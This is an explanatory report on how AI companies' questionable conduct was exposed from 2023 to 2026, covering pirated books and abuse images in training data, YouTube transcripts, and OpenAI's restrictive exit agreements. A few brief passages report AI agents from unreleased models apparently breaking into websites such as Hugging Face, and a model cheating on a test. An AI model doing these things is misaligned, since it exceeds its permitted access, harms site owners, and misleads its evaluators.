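# How questionable conduct at AI companies became public, 2023–2026

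## What outsiders can see of an AI company, and how to time an exposure

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), xAI (Grok), and the older technology firms Google and Meta. Since 2023, reporters, outside researchers, ordinary users and former employees have exposed conduct that these companies had hidden, denied or occasionally not noticed. They found, for example, pirated books in training data and contracts that forbade some departing staff to criticise their old employer. The companies have admitted some of this and still contest other parts.

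Questionable conduct covers deceiving the public or customers, breaking a published promise, concealing something that other people had good reason to know, suppressing criticism, and causing harm without telling the people harmed. It need not be illegal. Secrecy alone doesn't count, since every company keeps some things to itself. Declining to describe training data, for example, counts only if a law or the developer's own earlier statements obliged it to speak, or if somebody's rights depended on the answer. That last condition is loose, and some disputes between companies and their critics are about how to apply it.

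### What stays inside the company

An AI model is a huge file of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts until the model can produce useful text, images or computer code. The data used in training is among the things companies guard most closely. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. Companies averaged 15% on the five questions about the properties of the training data, such as its size and mix of languages, and eight scored zero. Only IBM named the sources of the data it licenses. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing the resources behind a model, which include data, computing power and cost.

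The average total fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. That probably overstates the change, because Wan and colleagues made several questions stricter, left only nine of the hundred unchanged, and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer and one of the better scorers, published figures for computing power, energy and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld them in 2025.

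The law now requires companies to disclose a little of this. California's *Civil Code section 3111* requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets from 1 January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act has a similar rule. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists broad categories: publicly available data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic (computer-generated) data. A novelist cannot tell from those categories whether a particular book was used. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the statute does not expressly require a list of individual works. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) attributes some of the secrecy to copyright lawsuits, which give defendants a reason to disclose little. xAI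 objects even to the summary, which it says would reveal trade secrets, and its appeal was still undecided in late November 2026.

Companies also keep most of their internal testing private. Only four of the 13 developers in the index had both evaluated a model's risks before release and published the results when the model came out. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure the model's abilities, and a model that has already seen the answers will seem more capable than it is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists other things an auditor could ask for, from system logs and monitoring dashboards to a seat in meetings.

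External evaluators, outside organisations that a company lets test its models or review its safety claims, see some of this material on terms that the company negotiates. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators may publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. Both companies have publicly endorsed editorial independence for evaluators. A third person said that a company's most valuable secrets can overlap with the facts an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

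AI companies also have whole models that outsiders cannot use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Outsiders know such models exist because an Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, but they cannot test the models at will. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of a model as well as what it releases.

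Staff contracts are private, as they are at any employer. A non-disparagement clause forbids a person to criticise the company. Vested equity is company shares or units that an employee has already earned, so a threat to take it away is a threat to take back pay for past work. A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports suspected wrongdoing to an authority, the press or the public. The transparency index includes a question on whether a company publishes a whistleblower policy, but none on the terms under which people leave.

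### What outsiders can inspect

Anyone with an account can question a chatbot and save the answers. Auditors call this black-box access. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) contrasts it with white-box access, where the auditor can also inspect the weights and the model's intermediate computations, and with "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, data and internal test results. Most people who have found questionable conduct by examining a company's product had only black-box access.

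An outsider's observation of a model's behavior is weak evidence partly because the provider can update the model without telling anyone, after which nobody outside can repeat the observation. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists this among the main obstacles to investigating AI from outside. Someone who records a strange answer on Tuesday and fails to get it again on Wednesday cannot tell whether the company changed something or the model's answer just varied by chance. Timestamped transcripts help, as do reports from many users who saw the same thing.

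Users can also sometimes get a chatbot to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives it before the user's first message. Some companies publish these instructions. Even when a company doesn't, its chatbot will often repeat them if a user asks in the right way. The chatbot may also make them up, so one user's screenshot is weaker evidence than the same wording from many separate conversations.

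Released weights are better evidence, because anyone can download the model and the company cannot change that copy afterwards. Five of the 13 developers in the index released the weights of their main model. If a company entered one version on a leaderboard (a public ranking of AI models by test results or human votes) and released another, people who run the download may notice that it behaves differently. Outsiders can learn little from weights about where the training data came from, though. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the full recipe for its training data.

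Companies also publish system cards, or model cards, which are their own accounts of a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Wan and colleagues found that these documents generally leave out basic facts about the model, such as its size. They can still help outsiders detect questionable conduct, because they record what a company said on a given date. The European training-data summaries serve the same purpose. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) carries a version number and the date of its last update, so a reader who keeps a copy can tell later whether the company has revised it.

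The last kind of evidence is the records that AI agents leave on other people's websites. An agent is an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing or running code, to complete a task, so outsiders may see traces of a model they cannot query. Mills attributes the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to unreleased models. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating that many incidents in September 2026. Some involved government websites, according to the headline of Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026). An incident under investigation is not yet a confirmed break-in, so the figure is a better measure of how much there is to check than of how much harm was done.

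The owner of such a website knows nothing about the model's internals or instructions, and may not know whose model it was, but can have a good log of what it did on the site. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outsiders often encounter behaviour that controlled tests never brought out. As a result, a company sometimes really had not noticed the conduct that outsiders reported.

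### Six detection channels

A detection channel is the route by which outsiders learned of the conduct. There are six:

- A leak, where internal documents or messages reach an outsider, as when a reporter obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots in 2025.
- Former staff, as when people who had left OpenAI spoke in 2024 about its exit agreements.
- Public technical evidence, which others can check for themselves, as when users got Grok to recite part of its system prompt in 2025.
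- Document checking, as when a researcher looks for the system card that a company promised with each release and finds none.
- An affected party, such as a website operator who finds an agent's break-in in the server logs.
- The company's own disclosure, for example a system card that describes how a model cheated on a test.

These categories overlap a little. A whistleblower who still works at the company and talks to a reporter anonymously belongs under leaks, and one who has resigned belongs under former staff, even if both describe the same meeting. An external evaluator's report is most like the company's own disclosure, because the company granted the access and may have had a say over the text. When several channels contributed, the one behind the first publication gets the credit and the rest count as confirmation.

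Checking documents has become much cheaper. For six companies that had not submitted their own reports, Wan and colleagues ran an AI agent alongside their human searchers. On average, the agent found information the humans had missed on 13 of the 100 questions per company, and missed information the humans had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so experts still had to read everything it found.

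### Six dates and three lags

Comparing cases requires the same six dates for each. The right-hand column below lists these dates for a fictional firm that trains a model on private messages its customers had deleted.

| Date | What fixes it | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct begins | The first act, contract or release | Day 0 |
| Company knows | The earliest sign that someone responsible knew | Day 30 |
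| Outsider detects it | The first person outside finds evidence | Day 100 |
| Publication | The first account that the public can read | Day 120 |
| Company admits it | The company first tells the people affected or the public | Day 123 |
| Company corrects it | A reversal or remedy takes effect | Day 150 |

Three lags follow by subtraction:

- Exposure lag = publication − start of conduct = 120 − 0 = 120 days.
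- Disclosure lag = company's admission − company's knowledge = 123 − 30 = 93 days.
- Correction lag = correction − publication = 150 − 120 = 30 days.

None of the three uses the date of detection, but that date splits the exposure lag into 100 days when nobody outside had noticed the conduct and 20 days between its discovery and the story. A long first period means the conduct was hard to see, while a long second period more likely means that someone was checking the facts, looking for a reporter or afraid to speak.

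The correction lag can be negative. If the firm in the invented case had quietly stopped on day 80, the lag would be 80 − 120 = −40 days, and publicity could not have caused the correction. If the firm had written to the affected customers on day 60, the disclosure lag would shrink to 30 days, even though no newspaper had yet reported the conduct. A company that adopts a practice as deliberate policy knows about it from day 0, which would lengthen the disclosure lag in the invented case to 123 days. If a company has never admitted the conduct, the disclosure lag is still growing.

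Real dates are rarely this clear. The date a company "knew" is the hardest to establish, because an engineer may have raised a problem months before any executive heard of it, and the proof is usually in private email. Often a report can give only a bound, such as "at least four months". Any collection of known cases is also biased, because conduct that began in 2026 can appear in it only if somebody exposed it within the year. Recent exposures will therefore look faster than they would if everything still hidden could be counted.

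### Admitted, documented, disputed, refuted

A standing applies to a single claim, and one case usually contains several. The invented firm might concede that it trained on deleted messages but deny that any manager approved it.

A claim is admitted when the company concedes the fact, whatever it says about motive or blame. An apology for "any confusion" doesn't count. A claim is documented when a contract, an archived web page, a server log or an output that others can reproduce establishes the fact without the company's help, even if the company denies it. A claim is refuted when evidence beyond the company's denial shows it to be false.

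The remaining claims are classed as "disputed", meaning that the company rejects the claim or gives another account, and nothing public settles the matter. This category also includes claims that rest only on unnamed sources, even when the company has not answered. That is slightly unfair to reporters with two dozen sources who agree, but readers can't check what those sources saw.

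## Pirated books, video transcripts and abuse images in training data

To find out what went into a model, an outsider has to establish what a dataset contains and that the company trained on it. Developers rarely volunteer either fact. But hobbyists and non-profit groups have published several huge datasets that AI companies then used, and anyone with enough disk space can download and inspect one. Evidence that a company used a dataset has to come from somewhere else, such as a research paper, a spokesperson or an employee.

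### Books3

The clearest example is Books3, a collection of pirated e-books. Shawn Presser, an independent developer, converted a copy of the pirate library Bibliotik to plain text and put it online in October 2020, according to the Wired article *The Battle Over Books3 Could Change AI Forever*. Presser wanted small developers to have the kind of data OpenAI was already using. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, then included Books3 in the Pile, a large free collection of English text.

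In the summer of 2023, the writer and programmer Alex Reisner obtained a copy of the Pile. His Atlantic article *Revealed* (Reisner, 2023) explains how he worked out which books were in it. The Pile was too big to open in a text editor, so he wrote a program to extract every line labelled "Books3". Each line held the full text of a book, with no separate label for its title or author. Most books print their ISBN, the number that identifies an edition, so he wrote a second program to extract these numbers and a third to look them up in an online book database. He identified more than 170,000 of roughly 190,000 entries. The rest had no ISBN or were missing from the database. By September 2023, when The Atlantic published *These 183,000 Books Are Fueling the Biggest Fight in Publishing and Tech* with a public search tool, he had authors for 183,000 of 191,000 titles.

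A match is strong evidence that the book is in the dataset, and others can repeat the work. *The books used to train LLMs* also extracted ISBNs from Books3 and found titles for about 72,000 of them, mostly in English. A missing name proves much less. Reisner told Literary Hub, in *Alex Reisner on Covering Books3 and Fighting Piracy*, that authors who don't find themselves in the database cannot assume their work is safe.

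Meta had named Books3 as a source in its February 2023 paper on the first LLaMA model. Bloomberg confirmed to Reisner that it had trained the first version of BloombergGPT on Books3 and said it would leave the dataset out of later versions. EleutherAI did not dispute having used it for the model GPT-J. Meta declined to comment in August. In September its spokesperson avoided the question and pointed to a court filing, which argued that neither LLaMA nor its outputs were "substantially similar" to the authors' books.

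A Danish anti-piracy group forced Books3 offline in July 2023, a month before Reisner's first article. By then, copies had spread across the internet, according to Quartz's *The pipeline that fed creative work into AI systems*.

### LibGen

OpenAI's data was harder to check because the company named two collections, Books1 and Books2, in its 2020 paper on GPT-3 without saying what was in them. Reisner reported in 2023 that some developers suspected Books2 came from pirate libraries such as Library Genesis (LibGen). Evidence from court discovery, in filings that were public by March 2025, showed that OpenAI had used LibGen and that Meta staff had downloaded it with permission from "MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg.

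For *The Unbelievable Scale of AI's Pirated-Books Problem* (Reisner, 2025), Reisner built another search tool from LibGen's catalogue, which listed more than 7.5 million books and 81 million research papers, without downloading the books. A hit in this tool is weaker evidence that a work was used for training than a hit in Books3. It shows that the work was in LibGen in January 2025, more than a year after Meta's download, and nobody outside the companies knows which parts of LibGen they kept for training.

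OpenAI acknowledged using the datasets but said that former employees had created them, that it last used them in 2021, and that they played no part in the models then behind ChatGPT. Meta declined to comment because of the litigation. It has also been accused of distributing pirated books, because the BitTorrent software used for such downloads normally uploads pieces of a file while downloading it. Meta said that it took precautions against this and that no facts show it distributed the books.

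### LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, with their captions. The non-profit LAION compiled it from a public crawl of the web, with funding from Stability AI. Developers used parts of it to train the Stable Diffusion image generators. The list itself contains no images, so a developer who wants to train on it downloads them from the original websites.

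In September 2023 the AI researcher Alex Champandard told David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, about a caption in the dataset that seemed to describe child abuse. Thiel's difficulty was that US law forbids people to search for or view such images, even for research. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), Thiel described a method that left the viewing to others:

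1. Thiel took the links that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be sexually explicit and sent the addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service. PhotoDNA fetches each image and computes a perceptual hash, a fingerprint that tolerates small changes to the picture, then compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images.
2. Thiel passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may lawfully look at them. They confirmed the real ones and removed mistakes.
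3. The dataset's creators had also computed a list of numbers representing the content of each image. Thiel used the lists for confirmed images to find others on similar themes, which gave hundreds of thousands of new candidates to send to PhotoDNA.
4. PhotoDNA cannot recognise an image that nobody has reported before. For those, Thiel ran a classifier from the child-safety group Thorn and sent the highest-scoring links to Canada.
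5. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children supplied cryptographic hashes, which match only an exact copy of a file. Thiel compared them with hashes already stored in the dataset.

The resulting report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), came out on 20 December. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), it counted 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, 1,008 of which outside organisations had validated. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead. Thiel's gut feeling was that the real number of instances could be two to five times the number found.

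LAION thinks that estimate is too high. In *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024), it says it compared the whole dataset with more than 16 million hashes from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, along with Thiel's own. It found 2,236 matching links, including Thiel's 1,008, and called this a strict upper bound. But the count covers only images those organisations already knew about, and LAION matched exact hashes, which miss resized copies. The two estimates don't really conflict, because Thiel was guessing at everything beyond the known files that LAION counted.

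The study also did not determine how much these images had affected any model. An image generator can combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about adult sex, so it could produce abuse images without having trained on any. Thiel's report says only that the real images probably had some influence.

People had raised the problem long before the study. In 2021 a lead engineer at LAION wrote on the group's public chat server that there was no guarantee its filters had removed every illegal link. In August 2022 someone reported a suspicious entry on Hugging Face, and a LAION-5B engineer replied seven months later. Axios reported in *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) that developers had been flagging some of the images in forums since April 2023. After Champandard complained publicly, a senior Hugging Face scientist replied that people had spent a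 lot of time looking for abuse images and found none.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out. This gives LAION a correction lag of minus one day, although the coming publicity clearly caused the withdrawal. LAION later complained that it had heard of the findings from Bloomberg rather than from Stanford, which had known of the links for weeks or months. Stability AI said that it had trained its models on a filtered subset, and that another company, Runway, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5. Google said it had used an earlier LAION dataset for one research model, which it never released.

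Cleaning the dataset took eight months. LAION deleted roughly 65 million other links along with those to abuse images, so that nobody could find the images by comparing the old and new versions. Thiel welcomed the new version but wanted the models withdrawn too. Runway took Stable Diffusion 1.5 off Hugging Face the day before the cleaned dataset appeared, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. A Berkeley researcher had asked the company about the model a few days earlier. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of old research models.

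### YouTube

Outsiders can't download private datasets, so reporters have to find people who worked on them. *How Tech Giants Cut Corners to Harvest Data for AI* (Metz and colleagues, 2024), an April 2024 New York Times investigation, reported that OpenAI had run short of good English text by late 2021. The company built a speech-recognition tool, Whisper, transcribed more than one million hours of YouTube videos and used the text to train GPT-4. YouTube's rules forbid automated downloading and any use of its videos in "independent" applications. Three people said OpenAI staff had discussed whether the plan might break those rules. Two said Greg Brockman, the company's president, had personally helped collect the videos.

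A million hours is about 114 years of video. At an ordinary speaking speed it comes to something like nine billion words.

OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the report. It said that each of its models has "a unique data set" and that it uses numerous data sources. The claim counts as disputed because no document is public and no witness has been named, although the sources for it agree in some detail and the company has had ample opportunity to deny it.

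Two people told Metz and colleagues that some employees at Google, which owns YouTube, knew OpenAI was training on YouTube transcripts but did not intervene, because Google had done the same and feared drawing attention to it. Google said it had not known about OpenAI's practices, and that its agreements with creators allowed its own use. A Meta employee supplied recordings of 2023 meetings in which managers considered buying the publisher Simon & Schuster. They also discussed taking more copyrighted text from the internet, even if that meant lawsuits. One executive said Meta could follow OpenAI's "market precedent".

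Three months later, in July 2024, Proof News' *Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic Used Thousands of Swiped YouTube Videos to Train AI* also examined the Pile, focusing on its YouTube Subtitles component. EleutherAI's founder Sid Black had assembled this component by running 495 search terms through a script. The reporters traced its 489 million words to 173,536 videos from more than 48,000 channels. Over 12,000 of the videos had since disappeared from YouTube. The reporters read companies' research papers and posts to find out who had used the data, and warned that their list of users could not be complete.

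Anthropic confirmed that it had used the Pile for Claude. It argued that YouTube's terms cover direct use of the platform and that it had not used YouTube directly, and it referred questions about violations to the Pile's creators. Salesforce confirmed using the Pile for "academic and research purposes", though it later released the resulting model publicly. Nvidia declined to comment. Apple did not respond at first but later said it had built its OpenELM model solely for research (Digital Trends, 2024).

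Anthropic may be right about the terms of service, but by its reasoning nobody with money is responsible, because a volunteer or non-profit does the copying and a company worth billions only uses the result.

### Balaji's argument and the fair-use reply

US copyright law permits some unlicensed copying as "fair use". Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on its market. In October 2024 Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, argued publicly that ChatGPT fails this test. *When does generative AI qualify for fair use?* (Balaji, 2024) uses published research and some arithmetic to make this case, and reveals nothing new about OpenAI's data.

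As evidence of market effect, Balaji cites a study which found that traffic to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell by about 12% after ChatGPT's release. Developers also pay some publishers for training data, so training without a licence deprives other owners of potential income. On the purpose of the use, Balaji argues that the harm to Stack Overflow arises because people use the chatbot as a substitute for the site. Balaji expects the nature of the works to matter least.

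The argument about the amount taken is the unusual one. A model seldom repeats its training text word for word, which suggests that it takes almost nothing. Balaji replies that copyright protects an author's choices as well as the exact words, and tries to measure how much information passes from the training data X to the outputs Y. The measure is

relative mutual information = [H(Y) − H(Y|X)] / H(X)

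H is entropy, the average unpredictability of text in bits. H(Y|X) is the entropy of a trained model's outputs, which is fairly easy to estimate. H(Y) is their entropy across all the datasets the developer might have used, which nobody can compute. If H(Y) is at least as large as H(X), the entropy of the training text, then the measure is at least

1 − H(Y|X) / H(X)

If English carries 0.95 bits per character and a chatbot's answer averages 0.19, the bound is 1 − 0.19/0.95, or 80%. For Balaji's sample answers from ChatGPT, the bound ranged from 73% to 94%.

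Those percentages don't measure copying. A chatbot that answered every question with the same refusal would have zero entropy, so the formula would give 100%, even though the refusal contained nothing from any book. The assumption about H(Y) fails in that case, and Balaji concedes that it may also fail for ChatGPT, because training on human ratings makes a model's answers more predictable. The measure also counts facts and grammar, which copyright does not protect, and it treats the training data as a single work, while courts compare one work at a time.

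The companies reply that their models produce new works and do not damage the market for the originals. *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use* (Charlesworth, 2025) summarises their argument as a claim that a model learns only things that copyright does not cover, and rejects it. The companies rely on a 2015 ruling that let Google scan whole books for a search engine that displayed only snippets. Jason Schultz of New York University told Reisner in 2023 that the industry's argument was strong, but that an unauthorised source could count against a company, especially one that knew where its books came from.

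The first big rulings on chatbots came in June 2025, when two federal judges in California ruled for Anthropic and Meta on training, in cases brought by book authors. The judges disagreed about substitution, Balaji's central point. Judge Vince Chhabria thought that a flood of competing machine-written works could defeat fair use, but found that the authors suing Meta had not proved it. Judge William Alsup rejected that theory but held that Anthropic could not claim fair use for the pirated books it had kept in a permanent library. In September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Edward Lee, a law professor, had told a Senate subcommittee in July that the fair use question was dividing federal judges (Lee, 2025). Neither ruling binds other courts, so the law Balaji was arguing about can still change.

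### Why exposure took years

| Practice | Began | Published | Exposure lag | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books3 in circulation | October 2020 | August 2023 | 34 months | Use admitted by Bloomberg, documented for Meta |
| YouTube Subtitles in the Pile | 2020 | July 2024 | At least 42 months | Use admitted by Anthropic and Salesforce |
| OpenAI's use of LibGen | 2021 or earlier | By March 2025 | About three years or more | Admitted |
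| Meta's use of LibGen | By January 2024 | By March 2025 | At least a year | Documented |
| Abuse images in LAION-5B | By August 2022 | December 2023 | At least 16 months | Admitted by LAION |
| OpenAI's YouTube transcripts | Late 2021 to early 2023 | April 2024 | 13 to 28 months | Disputed |

The investigations were quick, and most of the delay came before anyone with a reason to object had looked at the data. Thiel took about three months to get from the tip to the report, and Reisner obtained and published Books3 within one summer.

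Information about the Pile's contents was openly available. Presser had announced that Books3 was "all of Bibliotik", and if that counts as publication, the lag is zero. The lag in the table is instead measured from the first article that told authors whose books were included. When the Proof News story appeared, the software developer Simon Willison said it was nothing new because the Pile was four years old and widely used. That was true for people who build models, but none of the video-makers Proof News interviewed had known.

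The law discouraged the people most likely to find the abuse images in LAION-5B from searching for them. OpenAI's video transcripts stayed secret because the people who knew about them were not authorised to speak.

Thiel suspects that other image generators have similar problems, but could study LAION-5B only because its makers had published it. Inspecting datasets therefore exposes the more open developers first, which gives the others a reason to disclose less. Reisner noticed that Meta's paper on the second LLaMA model mentioned neither Books3 nor the Pile. The summaries that California now requires are too broad to replace the naming of specific datasets.

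## OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024

Former employees know things that can't be found by searching a dataset, but OpenAI's exit agreements were unusually restrictive. They required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep that promise secret, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The news site Vox exposed the practice on 17 May 2024, and OpenAI dropped it within a week.

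### How the contracts worked

OpenAI's staff held units in a holding company, Aestas, which entitled them to part of OpenAI's profits. According to Vox, this equity often made up most of an employee's expected pay. OpenAI was a private company, so staff could not sell their units on a stock exchange. They could sell only in tender offers, occasional sales that OpenAI organised.

OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) sets out the rules. Units normally vested over four years: none in the first year, a quarter on the first anniversary, and the rest in equal monthly instalments. Someone who left after 30 months would have earned 25% plus half of the remaining 75%, or 62.5%. Losing the other 37.5% is ordinary at a start-up, but OpenAI's terms also put the 62.5% at risk:

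1. Under section 7.5(c), a leaver had 60 days to sign a general release of claims. Otherwise all the leaver's units fell to zero, and the leaver had to return any payouts received on them since departing.
2. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue over past events. This one had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so OpenAI could write the text. The section protected a few rights from the release, such as certain overdue payments, but not the right to criticise.
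3. The release that OpenAI (2024) gave to departing staff ran to 25 paragraphs. Paragraph 14 prohibited "disparaging" statements as well as defamatory ones, so it covered true criticism if the speaker made it in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". It had no end date, which is why people call the ban lifelong.
4. Paragraph 10 required the signer to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". The signer could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, but was liable if any of them repeated it.
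5. Under paragraph 11, if OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal fees.

In return, the leaver kept the vested units and received nothing else.

The first Vox article, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. The 2024 wording is a little narrower, because it covers the "terms" and the settlement amount. The difference is small in practice, since a former employee who explained their silence by mentioning a non-disparagement clause would have revealed one of the terms.

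The Aestas agreement gave OpenAI other ways to apply pressure. Section 7.9 let the company's manager decide who could take part in a tender offer, so a former employee might keep their units but never be able to sell them. The company could also expel a unit-holder and then cancel their units if it decided in good faith that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests.

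### 17 to 23 May

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike left the company in the week of the first article. They had led its team on the long-term risks of AI. Leike's whole resignation message was "I resigned", and people outside OpenAI began to ask why nobody who left ever explained their reasons.

- Friday 17 May: Piper, who had seen the agreement, described it in Vox. OpenAI had not replied by the time of publication. A spokesperson then said that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources understood this to be a change of policy. Asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied: "This statement reflects reality."
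- Saturday 18 May: Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised on the social network X. Altman confirmed that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but wrote "i did not know this was happening and i should have".
- Wednesday 22 May: Vox published a second article by Piper, with company documents and a leaked message to staff from Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024), Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, answered questions about the agreements at that day's staff meeting. By evening OpenAI had told Vox that it would drop the clause and release most former staff from it.
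- Thursday 23 May: OpenAI sent former employees a memo, which CNBC (2024) saw. It told them that the company would not cancel their vested units "regardless of whether you executed the Agreement". Vox added three versions of the exit papers to its article.

That makes the correction lag six days.

### The denials and the documents

Piper had reported that OpenAI threatened departing employees' vested equity, and the documents support this. OpenAI's termination letter said that leavers were "required to sign" a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep the units they had earned. When one employee asked for two more weeks to read the release, an OpenAI representative replied by email that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". Altman acknowledged the provision behind the threat in his apology. No published document contradicts OpenAI's statement that it never cancelled anyone's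 vested equity, but it would not have needed to if the threat worked.

Altman also wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". Vox reported that when one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped mentioning cancellation and instead warned in new papers that anyone who did not sign would be excluded from future tender offers. The company could have kept Altman's promise and still left that person with equity they could not sell. Asked about this, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI did not expect that to change.

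Altman's claim that he did not know is disputed, and it is harder to judge. The Aestas agreement, dated 10 April 2023, contains the 60-day rule and has three Altman signatures, one for the company that managed Aestas and two on behalf of its members. The rule is on page 51, however, and chief executives do sign long documents that lawyers have drafted. Even a careful reader of that page would have learned only that the units depended on a release, and nothing about a ban on criticism. This supports Altman's claim about the ban but not about the equity, which was the subject of the apology. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the agreement without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologised for the distress and did not answer the question.

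Kwon conceded in a message to staff that the provision had existed since 2019, but added that the team "did catch this ~month ago". As general counsel, Kwon also signed the termination letter, which plainly states the 60-day rule. The published copy is dated only 2024, so readers cannot tell whether Kwon signed it before or after the team noticed the problem. If it was before, OpenAI's top lawyer signed a letter stating the rule without seeing anything wrong with it; if it was after, the company was still sending out a threat it knew it should withdraw.

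The disclosure lag depends on which of these dates is used. By Kwon's account, OpenAI knew for about a month before Altman told the public. Counting from the agreement that Altman signed, the lag was 13 months. If the company adopted the rule deliberately in 2019, the lag was roughly four and a half to five and a half years, the same as the exposure lag.

### Why the secret held

The practice may be older still. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong (aysja, 2024), says that since at least 2017 OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Kwon's date may refer only to when OpenAI linked these promises to equity.

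New employees' joining papers mentioned a general release, which most people would take to be a routine waiver of legal claims. Employees saw the full text only when they left, and paragraph 10 then barred those who signed from warning colleagues who had not yet resigned.

Departing employees also had little time to decide. The Aestas agreement allowed 60 days to sign the release, but the release itself expired after seven, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time. Vox reported that most former employees gave in. Those who signed and later had doubts still needed the company's permission to sell any units, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms with it.

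The release might not have survived a legal challenge. A contributor to *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued from general contract law that one party cannot impose new terms on the other without promising something new in return. The contributor had not seen the contracts or researched California law. OpenAI could have answered that the units had depended on a release from the start. It would have had more trouble explaining why a "release of claims" should include a lifelong ban on criticism. In the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, one signer wrote that they had recently received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. When signing, this person had assumed that the clause did not let OpenAI sue over a true and reasonable remark, because so strict a reading seemed absurd.

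But a former employee would have had to challenge the terms. The release required disputes to go to private arbitration and generally made the loser pay the winner's legal fees, so one who lost could have ended up with no equity and a large bill.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign the exit agreement. He had written publicly that he quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than humans). As he understood it, refusing meant giving up all his vested equity, which Piper wrote would probably have become a huge sum. OpenAI's later memo also covered people who had not signed, so by the company's account he never lost the equity, although he could not have known that when he refused.

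Because he had not signed, paragraph 10 did not bind him, and he could confirm publicly what the choice had been. Other former employees gave Vox documents that eventually ran to hundreds of pages. The most damaging one, the Aestas agreement, came to light because OpenAI cited it as the source of its authority while pressing its dispute with the employee who had hired a lawyer. Piper looked it up and found Altman's name three times on the signature page.

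Former staff therefore brought the agreements to light, and Kwon's leaked message confirmed their account. LessWrong users then tried to find out who was still bound by the non-disparagement clause. Some technology companies that might receive secret government orders regularly publish a notice, known as a warrant canary, that they have received none. If the notice disappears, readers can infer that the company may have received one. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* adapted this idea by asking former employees who were free of the clause to say so publicly. Silence is only weak evidence that someone is still bound, since many people don't want to discuss a former employer.

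### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, about OpenAI's agreements. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) made the complaint public on 13 July, after Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave the newspaper a letter from the whistleblowers to the SEC's chair.

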